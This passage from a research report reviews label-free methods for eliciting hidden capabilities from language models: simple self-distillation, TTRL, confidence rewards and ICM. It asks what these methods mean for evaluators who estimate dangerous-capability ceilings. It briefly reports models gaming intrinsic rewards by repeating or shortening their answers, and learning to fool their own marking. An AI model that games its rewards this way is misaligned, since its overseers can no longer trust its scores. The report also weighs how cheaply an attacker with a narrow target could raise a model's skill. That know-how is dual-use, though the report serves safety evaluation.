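| gpt-oss-20b | 69.1 → 74.4 | 86.1 → 88.0 | 67.6 → 70.7 |

The two Qwen instruct models gained far more than the rest. For Qwen3-30B-Instruct, v6 pass@1 rose by 6.5 points on easy problems, 14.2 on medium ones and 15.3 on hard ones. The Qwen thinking models gained only 2 to 3 points. This matters for ceilings because a model close to a dangerous threshold is more likely to resemble the thinking models than the instruct models.

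The smaller gains are also less certain. v6 has 131 problems, so each counts for about 0.8 points. The 12.9-point gain is therefore 17 problems, and the 2.1-point gain is fewer than three. The published scores have no error bars, and Zhang and colleagues searched over temperatures by scoring runs on the same 131 problems. The gains on v5 are a partial check, and Qwen3-30B-Thinking gained 0.8 points on that version.

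Two of the overall scores do not fit the breakdown by difficulty. For gpt-oss-20b, v6 pass@1 changed by +3.3 points on easy problems, −0.8 on medium ones and +1.7 on hard ones, so the overall gain cannot be the reported 5.3 points. The other rows imply about 31 easy, 39 medium and 61 hard problems, which would make the overall gain about 1.3 points. The same calculation gives Qwen3-30B-Thinking a gain of about 3.5 points instead of the reported 2.1.

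### Comparison with better decoding

Since the trained and original models ran at different temperatures, the gain might have come from the decoding settings alone. To test this, Zhang and colleagues swept the temperature of the original models and compared each model's best result with its result after SSD.

| Model | SSD's lead over the best setting found for the original, v6 pass@1 |
|---|---|
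| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 11.8 points |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 5.8 points |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 2.2 points |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 1.1 points |

Temperature made little difference to the original models. Qwen3-30B-Instruct stayed between 41.3% and 43.5% across the whole sweep. An evaluator who had tuned only the temperature would therefore have missed nearly all of the gain. (Whether repeated sampling would have revealed it is a separate question, taken up later.)

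### Locks and forks

Zhang and colleagues explain the gain by distinguishing two kinds of position in a program. At a lock, only one token is right. After `if n ==`, for example, the program may need one particular value, but the model still gives some probability to many wrong tokens. At a fork, several tokens are reasonable and lead to different solutions, such as a loop or a recursive call. At a low temperature, the model rarely picks a wrong token at a lock, but it also nearly always picks the most likely token at a fork. Raising the temperature adds variety at forks and errors at locks.

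Suppose a program has one fork and three locks. At the fork, the branch that leads to a solution has probability 0.3 and the dead end has 0.7. At each lock, the right token has probability 0.9 and each of ten wrong tokens has 0.01.

| | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right branch at the fork | 16% | 30% | 40% |
| Right token at one lock | 99.9% | 90% | 49% |
| Whole program correct | 15% | 22% | 5% |
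| Whole program correct, if the locks had no wrong tail | 16% | 30% | 40% |

Removing the tail at the locks makes the high temperature usable, and Zhang and colleagues argue that SSD does roughly this. At each position, the training samples contain only the set S of tokens that survived truncation. They show that the loss then splits into three parts, plus a constant:

loss = −log(probability the model gives to S) + (1 − T) · H + T · KL

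Here T is the training temperature, H measures how evenly the model spreads its probability within S, and KL measures how far the model, run at temperature T, is from the sampling distribution. The first part pushes probability out of the tail. When T is above 1, the factor (1 − T) is negative, so training also favours a more even spread among the tokens that remain. At a lock, training mainly cuts the tail because only one or two tokens remain. Several remain at a fork, and their probabilities become more equal.

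The SSD paper includes a small artificial task, with one fork and three locks on each successful path, where the chance of success can be calculated exactly. SSD raised the best achievable success rate from 8.3%, at temperature 0.64, to 13.8%, at temperature 2.09. The task was designed around the paper's hypothesis, so this result shows only that the mechanism can work. Measurements on Qwen3-30B-Instruct are also consistent with the mechanism. After SSD, the model put more of its probability on its top few tokens, and raising the temperature spread probability over more alternatives.

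Their case that no decoding setting could do the same is weaker. Their software applies the temperature before truncating. In the example above, at T = 2, a top-p of 0.8 keeps seven wrong tokens at each lock because the temperature has already raised their probabilities. Truncating first would remove all ten wrong tokens, keep both branches at the fork, and give the full 40% with no training. Zhang and colleagues reply that truncating first still relies on the original model's ranking, which may put a wrong token above a useful one. That is a fair point in theory, but they did not test the reversed order, and an evaluator could do so with little compute.

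### Training on gibberish

In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues sampled answers from Qwen3-30B-Instruct at temperature 2.0 with no truncation and trained on all of them. About 62% of the answers contained no extractable code, and others began sensibly but broke down into a mixture of languages. Pass@1 still rose by 5.7 points, to 48.1%, and pass@5 by 10.5 points, to 64.0%.

These are the best figures from 100 combinations of checkpoint and evaluation temperature, but 62 of the 100 beat the original model's 42.4%, so the improvement is unlikely to be the result of a lucky pick. The model is also very unlikely to have improved by imitating good programs. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the useful signal comes from how the sampling reshapes token probabilities.

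*Ambient LLMs* (2026) provides some independent evidence that such text carries a signal. A small model trained only on high-temperature gibberish wrote clean English. However, the training used a loss designed to undo the temperature, and it aimed to recover the original distribution rather than improve on it.

The lock-and-fork account does not fully explain the gibberish run. Sampling at temperature 2.0 without truncation raises each probability to the power 1/2. If the model had learned that distribution exactly, running it at temperature 0.9 would be the same as running the original at 2.0 × 0.9 = 1.8 with the same truncation, so changing the temperature could have achieved the same result without training. The gain over decoding must therefore come from the model's inexact fit to that distribution, or from some other change in its behaviour.

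### What a rise in pass@5 can show

If SSD works by sharpening, it should lower pass@k when k is large. Zhang and colleagues found that pass@5 often rose more than pass@1, and took this as a sign that SSD preserves diversity. The result rules out a collapse onto one answer per problem, but it is compatible with sharpening, because the losses that sharpening predicts appear at k much larger than 5.

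Suppose a test has ten hard problems. Training raises the chance of a correct answer from 10% to 30% on five of them and lowers it from 1% to zero on the other five.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 5.5% | 15% |
| pass@5 | 23% | 42% |
| pass@1,000 | nearly 100% | 50% |

Pass@5 rises by more than pass@1 even though the model has permanently lost the ability to solve half of the problems. In the Apple study, pass@5 also had room to rise, unlike pass@8 in the earlier example of 100 questions, because Qwen3-30B-Instruct began at only 31% on the hard problems. Zhang and colleagues took ten samples per problem, which is too few to detect the loss of answers that appear once in a hundred tries.

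### Whether the answers changed in length

A score on programming problems can also rise because more answers finish, or because the model reasons for longer before writing its program. The experimental appendix reports neither answer length nor the share of answers that finished, so it rules out neither explanation. The 128,000-token limit leaves room for long answers, but a model stuck in a loop would still reach it.

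The starting scores, at least, look sound. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports 34.4% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct and 54.0% for Qwen3-4B-Thinking on LiveCodeBench v6, both within half a point of Zhang and colleagues' figures. The two models are the same size, but the Thinking model scores about 20 points higher and writes about six times as much, averaging 18,125 tokens per answer against 2,927. If SSD taught the instruct models to reason for longer, that could explain part of their gain. It would also fit the small gains of the thinking models, which already reason at length.

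SSD also changed scores outside competitive programming. On CruxEval, a test of understanding code, Qwen3-4B-Thinking before training scored 43.0% at predicting a program's input, about half the score of its instruct counterpart. A gap that large suggests unfinished or badly formatted answers more than a lack of understanding. SSD raised the score to 52.4%. Llama-3.1-8B's score on the AIME mathematics competition fell from 4.7% to 0.3%, because after training it often wrote a block of code where the test required a number. Training on programming answers evidently changes how a model presents its answers as well as how it chooses between tokens.

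The 30B models' scores changed by about two points or less on the appendix's tests of mathematics, code and general knowledge. Smaller models were less stable. Qwen3-4B-Instruct fell from 61.3% to 55.0% on AIME 2024 and from 47.5% to 31.7% at writing shell commands. SSD therefore appears to improve the kind of task it trains on.

### Attempts by other groups

No independent group appears to have repeated the full recipe by December 2026, but three have run something close to it.

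*Self-Verified Distillation* (Lee and Liang, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B on its own unfiltered answers as a control for a method in which the model checks its own work. The model's programming scores fell by 2.1 points on the paper's version of LiveCodeBench v5 and 1.1 on v6. Its mathematics score on AIME 2026 rose from 59.3% to 62.3%, and its score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, rose from 50.8% to 56.1%.

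This is nearly the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues found, but the recipes differ in ways that could matter. Lee and Liang sampled at temperature 0.8, while Zhang and colleagues used 1.1 to 1.6 for the Qwen models. Lee and Liang also used a learning rate four times as high and removed unfinished answers and answers with no final result. That filter needs no answer key, but it could by itself teach a model to finish more often. When Qwen3-4B filtered its own answers by checking them repeatedly, the programming scores rose by about 4 points on each version.

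In *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, Light, Cui and colleagues (2026) adapted SSD to longer tasks, in which an agent edits files and runs commands to fix bugs in real software. Qwen3.5-4B improved from 44.2% to 47.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a gain of 14 tasks out of 500, which could be due to chance alone. This was not a strong test of SSD, because they sampled at temperature 1 without truncation, where SSD should have little effect on average.

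Light and colleagues' own method did somewhat better, at 49.2%. The agent writes an explanation of each attempt and trains only on the explanations. Withholding the final test result made no difference to the score, although the agent still saw the output of any tests it ran itself. Light and colleagues had also chosen training tasks that the model sometimes solved and sometimes failed, and choosing those tasks requires a checker. They also report that the method taught the model to solve tasks on which 64 earlier attempts had all failed. The success rates reached 1.75% on one of these tasks and 3.29% on another. A model that already had those rates would fail 64 times in a row about 32% and 12% of the time, so the training may have added little.

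In *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026), plain fine-tuning on a model's own unfiltered answers raised its score by 1.3 points. When the experimenters replaced 75% of the answers with wrong ones, the same fine-tuning left the model 4.4 points below its starting score. Gibberish did no harm in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, possibly because random text doesn't push the model in a consistent direction, as fluent wrong answers do.

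### When the teacher sees the answer

Several other studies from 2026 report that self-distillation damages reasoning, but most of them concern a different procedure, usually called on-policy self-distillation. The model generates an answer, and a second copy, the teacher, receives that answer with extra information in its prompt, such as a correct solution or the results of software tests. Training then moves the first copy's probabilities towards the teacher's, token by token. The extra information normally comes from an answer key or a checker, so the procedure is not label-free.

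*Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model expresses much less doubt when it can see the solution. On 100 mathematics problems, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B averaged 13,054 tokens per answer, including about 180 words such as "wait" and "maybe". When given the solution, it averaged 1,873 tokens and about nine such words. A student model trained to match this style learns to write as though it already knew the answer. In the paper's experiments, on-policy self-distillation cut performance on AIME 2024 by about 40%.

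In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) tested five thinking models on competition mathematics. They found relative drops of up to 17% after self-distillation, with the largest drops when the models could write long answers. The trained models had fewer forks in their reasoning and went back to correct themselves less often. Distillation from a larger teacher without privileged information improved thinking models, but adding that information reversed the gain.

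Programming gains from this procedure have also shrunk under closer study. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, point out that one widely cited result came from training and testing on the same LiveCodeBench problems. When they separated the two sets, the method lowered three models' scores on unseen problems by 2.5, 0.5 and 9.9 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning with a checker raised scores by 2.6 to 4.9 points. This objection does not apply to SSD, which took its training problems from a separate collection. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues also found that a related method's gains in mathematics came mostly from transferring the habits of a model's thinking mode to its ordinary mode, and much less from the solutions the teacher saw. SSD's instruct models could have gained in a similar way if their answers grew longer.

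In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026), Qwen3-4B improved at programming early in training, then got worse as the length limit cut off more of its answers. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* reports that the trained models gave less varied answers. They did well on a first attempt, but further attempts added little.

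It is uncertain how far these harms carry over to SSD, because its training answers come from the model with nothing added to the prompt. Kim and colleagues compared the two kinds of answers by fine-tuning the same DeepSeek model on 800 correct answers it had written with the solution in view, and separately on 800 correct answers it had written without help.

| Fine-tuned on | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 |
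|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting model) | 54.8 | 37.9 | 92.2 |
| Answers written without help | 51.0 | 40.0 | 90.9 |
| Answers written with the solution in view | 20.2 | 12.7 | 65.5 |

The unaided answers are the closer match to SSD, although a checker had selected them for correctness. Training on them left the scores roughly unchanged, and the severe damage came from the extra information.

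### What a run costs

Zhang and colleagues give no running time, but their stated run sizes allow a rough estimate of the number of tokens sampled. If Qwen3-30B-Instruct writes answers of about 2,900 tokens, as Qwen3-4B-Instruct does, sampling the training data produces about 30 million tokens. A thinking model that writes 18,000 tokens per answer would produce about 184 million.

Fine-tuning Qwen3-30B-Instruct covers 2,500 × 32 = 80,000 examples. That is about 230 million tokens if each example holds one answer, or about 5.2 billion if each is packed to its limit of 65,536 tokens. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per token for each active parameter, and this model uses 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters per token. Eight B200 GPUs at a tenth of their peak speed would need between 40 minutes and 15 hours.

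Light and colleagues put an 8.3-hour run on eight GPUs of the same type at $500, or about $60 an hour. At that rate, the fine-tuning costs between $40 and $900, and sampling should add a few hours at most. Training cost is proportional to the number of active parameters, so a model with ten times as many would cost about ten times as much to train. That would still be far below the seven-figure budget that Wallace and colleagues assumed for their adversary.

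The method also requires only modest skill. Amirani Labs' *mlx-ssd*, a free software package, runs it with one command for sampling and another for training, using preset values from the Apple study. But those presets fit particular models and one kind of task. Zhang and colleagues could compare settings only because their benchmark came with test cases. Someone working from questions with no known answers would have to borrow the settings or guess, and in the gibberish experiment 38 of the 100 combinations did no better than the original model.

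## Experiments that reward agreement or confidence

Simple self-distillation gives every sample the same weight, so the model learns as much from its worst programs as from its best. Reinforcement learning with an intrinsic reward first scores each sample by its agreement with the others or by the model's confidence in it.

### Two kinds of reward

An agreement reward is the majority-vote reward of the theory section. If a* is the most common final answer among the samples, each response y earns

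r(y) = 1 if its answer is a*, and 0 otherwise

A confidence reward can score a response without comparing its answer with any other. One common version averages the log-probabilities of the response's tokens:

r(y) = (1/L) · Σ log π(yₜ | prompt and earlier tokens)

Here L is the number of tokens, and π is the probability the model gave to each one. A response whose tokens each had probability 0.9 scores −0.11, and one whose tokens each had probability 0.5 scores −0.69. Other versions use the probabilities of all the tokens the model could have written next. Token-level entropy gives a higher reward when the probability is concentrated on a few tokens, and self-certainty gives a higher reward the further the distribution is from uniform.

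Agreement rewards need answers that a program can compare, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. Two working plans for breaking into a network could share hardly any words, so a program could not easily match them. Confidence rewards apply to any text. Both kinds of reward push the model towards outputs it was already more likely to produce, as the convergence theorem in the theory section predicts.

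### Training on the test questions

The best-known agreement method is test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which Zuo, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *TTRL* in April 2025. It trains a model on the same questions it will then answer. For each question, the model writes 64 responses, a vote over all 64 sets the label, and 32 of the responses are used for training. Each pass over the questions repeats the vote. The researchers made 80 passes over the 30 problems of the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, 30 over AMC (an easier competition) and 10 over MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The AIME run produced about 154,000 responses, or at most about 470 million tokens at the usual limit of 3,072 per response. They used eight Nvidia A100 GPUs, which are older and slower than the B200s in the Apple study.

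| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (base) | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (base) | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking switched off | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |
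| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B (thinking) | 51.7 → 69.2 | 81.6 → 88.9 | 89.6 → 90.9 | – |

The mathematics gains are large and extend to instruct and thinking models. Scores on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, changed by less than five points in every case. Of the four tests, it is the closest to the knowledge questions in a biology evaluation. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%. Most of these models started not far above that, so a vote among their answers carries little information.

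Zuo et al. also claim that TTRL exceeds the majority vote it trains on. On AMC, single responses from the trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored more than 20 points higher than a vote over 16 responses from the starting model. He et al., some of whom also worked on TTRL, extended the comparison to 1,024 votes. The starting 1.5B model scored 37.3% by voting, and the trained one scored 48.9% with single responses. For the 7B model, the scores were 50.8% and 68.1%. (The paper labels these scores AIME 2024, but they match TTRL's results on AMC.) On MATH-500, training on votes did nearly as well as training on the true answers to the same 500 questions.

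TTRL can exceed the starting vote without contradicting the convergence theorem, because training on one question also changes the answers to others. It is less clear how far TTRL exceeds the vote. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) reports 49.4% on AMC for a vote over 16 responses from the starting 1.5B model, level with TTRL's score. The next section discusses such disputes over baselines.

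### What thirty problems can teach

Someone with a fixed target has a list of questions to answer and no reason to care whether the model improves on anything else, so they can train the model on those questions. An evaluator can do the same and use the answer key only for the final marking, although training on the test questions would be cheating on an ordinary benchmark.

However, the gains don't depend much on which questions the model trains on. Liao and colleagues report Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's scores on all three mathematics tests after TTRL on each one.

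| TTRL on | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.7 | 28.6 | 32.7 |
| AIME 2024 | 15.8 | 42.9 | 65.5 |
| AMC | 11.5 | 48.9 | 66.6 |
| MATH-500 | 10.8 | 43.2 | 73.0 |

Training on 30 AIME problems raised the model's MATH-500 score by 33 points, compared with 40 points from training on MATH-500 itself. The model probably learned a better way of answering, since 30 problems, most of them too hard for it, cannot have taught it that much mathematics.

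Results from Zuo and colleagues support the same conclusion. They split MATH-500 into its five levels of difficulty and trained the same model on each. Before training, it solved 25.9% of the easiest problems and 32.5% of those at level 4, so something other than difficulty was lowering its score. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, close enough to the limit of 3,072 that many probably never finished. After training, they averaged 624 tokens, and the score rose 45 points to 71.2%. The gain at the hardest level was 17 points.

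The method can also fail outright. With an unsuitable temperature or batch size, the model's outputs on AIME stayed as varied as before and its score did not rise. An attacker would at least notice this failure without an answer key, because varied outputs are easy to see.

### Early gains and later collapse

He et al. used many more questions and much longer training. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems with the majority-vote reward, and trained another copy on the true answers. At first the label-free copy did as well as the supervised one on three competition tests, and sometimes better. Then its accuracy fell, even as its samples agreed with one another more and more.

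For five intrinsic rewards, He and colleagues then varied the temperature, the size of the updates, the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and the number of samples per question. With majority voting, making many small updates on each batch of samples led to collapse within 20 steps. The model collapsed within 180 steps with 32 responses per question and within 220 steps with 16, but with eight or fewer it completed a full pass through the data without collapsing. The penalty delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. When they combined the most stable settings, the model still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or four passes.

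Extra votes hasten the collapse, which is surprising because Wang et al. proved that they make the winner of the vote depend less on chance. He et al. suggest that a more consistent winner also strengthens the training signal, so the model sharpens faster. If so, collapse comes from too much sharpening rather than unlucky votes, and drawing more samples cannot prevent it.

Accuracy also falls further than sharpening alone predicts, since sharpening would leave it at the score of the original vote. He et al. measure collapse by the share of responses that get the same reward they would have received from the true answers, and they date it from the step where that share drops below 1%. A share that low means that nearly all of the responses agree with the majority and nearly all of them are wrong. A model could reach this state by repeating a stock answer without solving anything.

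The five rewards failed in three ways:

- **Gradual decline.** Majority voting and self-certainty lost accuracy slowly, with no obvious change in how the answers looked.
- **Shortening.** One reward was the plain probability of the whole response, which favours short texts, so the model learned to write very little.
- **Repetition.** The two entropy-based rewards average over tokens, so padding a response with text that is nearly certain raises the average. The model learned to repeat itself.

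Anyone reading the outputs would notice if they became shorter or repetitive. A gradual decline in accuracy is harder to catch without an answer key, because the reward keeps rising. Someone training a model on a task they cannot grade would have to guess when to stop.

He et al. call collapse inevitable, but their results don't support a claim that strong. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small thinking model, kept more than 80% of its rewards correct throughout its run. Self-certainty with the penalty did not collapse either, though it brought little improvement.

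Their results on model size are harder to interpret. Qwen3-4B collapsed sooner than Qwen3-1.7B, and an 8B model collapsed about 40 steps sooner than a 3B model from the same family. Zuo and colleagues found that larger models end up with higher scores after TTRL. Both findings could be true, since a larger model might gain more before it collapses. Neither group trained a model above 32 billion parameters, so the trend at frontier scale is unknown.

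The time a model takes to collapse may be useful to evaluators. Across seven models, those that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary reinforcement learning with true answers, and finding the point of collapse took less than a fifth as many tokens as that training. He and colleagues say that this measure needs no answer key, although they define it by comparing the training rewards with rewards based on the true answers. This hardly matters to evaluators, who have the answers to their own tests. Seven models and one mathematics test are a weak basis for a forecast, but the check takes little compute.

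### Small training sets

Whether training collapses depends heavily on the number of problems. He and colleagues repeated the majority-vote training on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems, always for 600 steps. Runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while those with 512 or more collapsed. Repeats with different random samples gave the same result. Training on the 40 AMC 2023 problems was also stable and raised the score on AIME.

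Their explanation is that a small set changes the model only locally. After 600 steps on 32 problems, the model had moved about half as far from its starting point as after 600 steps on 512. Another, simpler factor may be that training more or less stops once the model has reached agreement on the 32 questions. When all the responses to a question agree, none of them scores above the average, so the model has little left to learn from that question.

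A narrow target is therefore safer for an attacker than a broad one. A hundred questions about one piece of equipment or one kind of software would fall within the stable range, and the attacker would not need to judge when to stop.

A model trained on a small set mostly learns confidence. Of the 25 single-problem runs described earlier, only three changed the model's answer, two from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. The outcome depended on whether the sample with the highest reward was usually correct.

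In the earlier run on 32 problems with mistaken majorities, one or two majority votes were correct in the first steps and none were after step 100. The improvement on AIME and AMC therefore cannot have come from learning correct answers, which again suggests that training changed how the model answers.

### Base models and instruct models

One such change is simple formatting. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained several models with confidence rewards on 7,500 mathematics problems, using 128 problems per step. (They are not the Zhang and colleagues of the Apple study.) The table gives MATH-500 scores under the self-certainty reward.

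| Model | Start | Step 20 | Step 40 | Step 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B (base) | 52.4 | 58.3 | 52.6 | 45.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.6 | 62.1 | 59.1 | 49.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (base) | 53.2 | 63.0 | 64.6 | 67.0 |

The ordinary base model improved for about 20 steps, a third of one pass through the data, and then fell below its starting performance. Its instruct version got worse from the start. Only the model with extra mathematical pretraining kept improving.

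A breakdown of the Qwen2.5-3B answers explains the early gain. The starting model got 291 of the 500 problems right, but 31 of those answers were in the wrong format, which left 260 that counted. After 20 steps it got 289 right, and all but one were in the right format. The number that counted therefore rose by 28 while the number of correct answers fell by two. By step 40 only 261 were right. (The text of the paper gives 235, but its own breakdown shows that 235 is the number of wrong answers.)

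Response length also affects scores. *No Free Lunch* includes responses in which the untrained Qwen3-1.7B finds the correct answer, then keeps checking it until it hits the limit of 3,072 tokens. Training made words such as "but" and "wait" rarer, so the model finished in time. Later in training it checked its work too little and stopped at wrong answers. With the token-level entropy reward, Qwen3-4B rose from 59.1% to 79.8% on MATH-500 by step 60. In the same run, its score on AIME 2025, where the limit was 20,480 tokens, fell from 50.0% to 38.5%. The drop is only about three problems, but it hints that much of the MATH-500 gain would disappear with a higher token limit.

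The researchers attribute the difference between base and instruct models to entropy, meaning how widely a model spreads its probability over next tokens. They blended the weights of the base and instruct versions in different proportions. Blends with a starting entropy of about 0.49 or more improved, and those at 0.44 or below did not. But blending in more of the instruct model also improves formatting, so the experiment doesn't show whether entropy or formatting explains the difference.

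The finding that instruct models get worse rests on one instruct model and its blends, and on confidence rewards alone. Every instruct model in the TTRL table improved under an agreement reward. The two Qwen3 models that the study calls base models may be the finished releases, judging by their names, AIME scores and long reasoning. If they are, some already post-trained models did gain from confidence rewards, at least under a tight length limit. For ceilings, the safest reading is that label-free training helps most with models that are worst at showing the abilities they already have, a weakness that a careful evaluator would fix.

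### When the majority is wrong

Zuo and colleagues argue that wrong votes do less harm than one would expect. On AIME 2024, the first votes of Qwen2.5-Math-7B were right on only 37% of problems, yet 92% of individual responses got the reward that the true answer would have given them. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". The model's mistakes were so scattered that most wrong responses disagreed with the vote and correctly received no reward.

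Suppose 32 responses include five with the same wrong answer, three with the right answer, and 24 with wrong answers that all differ. The five receive a reward of 1 and the rest receive 0, so the reward is correct for 24 responses and incorrect for eight, including all three with the right answer. TTRL subtracts the average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. If a share f of the responses receives the reward, training makes each of those more likely with weight √((1 − f)/f) and each of the others less likely with weight √(f/(1 − f)). In this example, each response with the common wrong answer is made more likely with weight 2.3, while each response with the right answer is made less likely with weight 0.43, the same as the other wrong ones.

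Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *What If Consensus Lies?*, point out that this push is strongest where the consensus is weakest. Each response that gives the winning answer gets a weight of 0.33 if that answer has 90% of the votes, and 3 if it has 10%. Lucky hits may explain why training on AIME does not go wrong at once, but not how the right answer could gain on a question where the vote is wrong.

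Yan and colleagues therefore reward the leading answer only if it has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads the runner-up by more than 12.5 percentage points. They also penalise answers that are both rare and uncertain. The method still uses no labels, and it makes a large difference for some models. On Minerva, a benchmark of quantitative reasoning problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at 10.1%. With 64 samples per question, ordinary TTRL peaked at 10.8% before getting much worse, while the stricter method reached 43.1%. But with Qwen2.5-3B, ordinary TTRL did better on the same benchmark, scoring 33.5% against the stricter method's 29.5%.

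Another variant, from Wang and colleagues, makes smaller changes where the vote is close. It matched or beat the strongest earlier method in 24 of 30 pairings of model and test. Neither variant can correct a majority that is both confident and wrong. But the results on Minerva should worry an evaluator who tries one label-free recipe, sees it fail, and concludes that the model has no further capability to bring out.

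Results on mathematics may also overstate how well these methods work. Liao and colleagues found that the majority answer is wrong much more often on harder problems. They also tried TTRL on logic puzzles about two characters, each of whom either always lies or always tells the truth, and the model's accuracy dropped from 52.1% to 48.6%.

### Labels that predict one another

Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) checks for agreement among answers to different questions, rather than among several answers to one question as voting does. Wen, Ankner and colleagues developed it, mostly at Anthropic, for tasks where the model labels claims as true or false (*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, 2025). The method searches for a set of labels that the model treats as examples of one idea.

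They score a set of labels by how well each one can be predicted from the rest:

score = α · Σ log P(label i | claim i and all the other labelled claims) − number of contradictions

Simple rules determine what counts as a contradiction. For example, two different answers to the same sum cannot both be right. Without these rules, the model could sometimes get a high score by giving every claim the same label. The number α sets the balance between the two parts.

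Checking every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the algorithm searches step by step:

1. Give random labels to a few claims, typically eight.
2. Pick another claim, and give it the label that the model finds most likely after reading the claims labelled so far.
3. Repair any contradictions this causes, changing earlier labels if necessary.
4. Keep the change if the score rises. If the score falls, keep it only occasionally, and less often as the search goes on.

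The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the finished labels and compared the results with fine-tuning on true labels, or on human labels where true labels weren't available for training. They used pretrained Llama 3.1 models, with 8 billion parameters for the first task and 70 billion for the others.

| Task | ICM labels | True labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school mathematics problem correct? | 77.0 | 78.1 | – |
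| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 90.9 | 92.0 | – |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0 | – | 65.5 |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7 | 80.5 | – |

The same models often did no better than guessing on the first three tasks when given only a well-designed prompt, so an evaluator who relied on prompting would have greatly underestimated them. Tolerance of label errors does not fully explain the result for solutions to mathematics problems, because performance dropped when Wen and colleagues replaced the ICM labels with true labels randomly corrupted to the same accuracy. The errors in ICM's labels apparently fit the model's existing representation of the task.

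Where true labels existed, though, ICM scored about a point below fine-tuning on them. This is reassuring for tests with a reliable answer key, because an evaluator can fine-tune on the true labels and do at least as well. The risk is in tasks that people judge badly. Human annotators got only 60% on the blog posts, so an evaluator who relied on their labels could miss ability that the model can bring out by itself.

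Wen and colleagues also tried ICM on a model that was then at the frontier, which is rare in this field. They had the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet label 5,000 pairs of replies according to which was more helpful, harmless and honest. They trained a reward model on those labels, and used it to train an assistant over 250,000 episodes. For comparison, they trained another assistant with a reward model based on Anthropic's production-grade human labels. A reward model based on Claude 4 Opus then scored both. The assistants came out level on average. The label-free one was better at chat and safety, and worse at mathematics and coding. (In an earlier version, Anthropic did much the same with Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the label-free reward model beat the human-supervised one on a standard test.)

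The Claude result shows that label-free training can work on a large, modern model. It is weaker evidence about ceilings, because the experiment measured how highly another model rated the replies, and the label-free assistant was weaker in mathematics and coding, the areas that most resemble tests of dangerous skill.

ICM works only if the concept the trainer wants is the one most salient to the model. Wen and colleagues built a task in which the poem that mentioned the sun always counted as the better of two. This preference was arbitrary, and ICM did no better than chance. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) describes a less artificial problem.

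The researchers added irrelevant cues to a set of mathematics claims. A cue about sycophancy (flattering agreement with the user) cut the accuracy of most label-free methods by more than ten points. Cues about punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than five points, and cues about grammatical tense by less than two. The researchers suspect that sycophancy stands out more to a model than punctuation or tense, so the labels track sycophancy instead of truth. Something similar could happen with laboratory protocols if sounding professional stands out more than being correct.

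### Rewards with an outside check

All of the rewards described so far come from the model's own outputs. He and colleagues contrast them with external rewards, which come from something independent of the model, such as a compiler, a proof checker or a simulator. External rewards also need no human labels, and they remain more reliable during long training because whether a program passes its tests doesn't depend on the model's confidence.

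Liao and colleagues added such a check to TTRL. A small second model turns the calculations in each response into a Python program and runs it. If the output matches the response's answer, that response counts for several votes (five in the best setting for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B). The checked version beat plain TTRL in all 15 pairings of model and test, but most of the gains were modest. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, for example, rose from 15.8% to 20.8% on AIME and from 73.0% to 74.6% on MATH-500. The check was weak, judging only about 73% of that model's responses correctly. On the logic puzzles, where a solver can test the whole answer, the checked version reached 78.5%, whereas plain TTRL had made the model worse.

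Self-checking, where the model marks its own work, falls between the two kinds of reward. He et al. tried it on puzzles in which the model must combine given numbers arithmetically to reach a target. The rewards became less accurate around step 200 as the model learned to fool its own marking, but they then recovered, and the model kept improving. An instruct model's score rose from just over 60% to more than 80%. He et al. class this reward as external, but this report counts it as label-free because the model itself is the judge. Self-checking worked because checking a solution to these puzzles is far easier than finding one. Even so, the base model succeeded with only one of the two checking prompts they tried.

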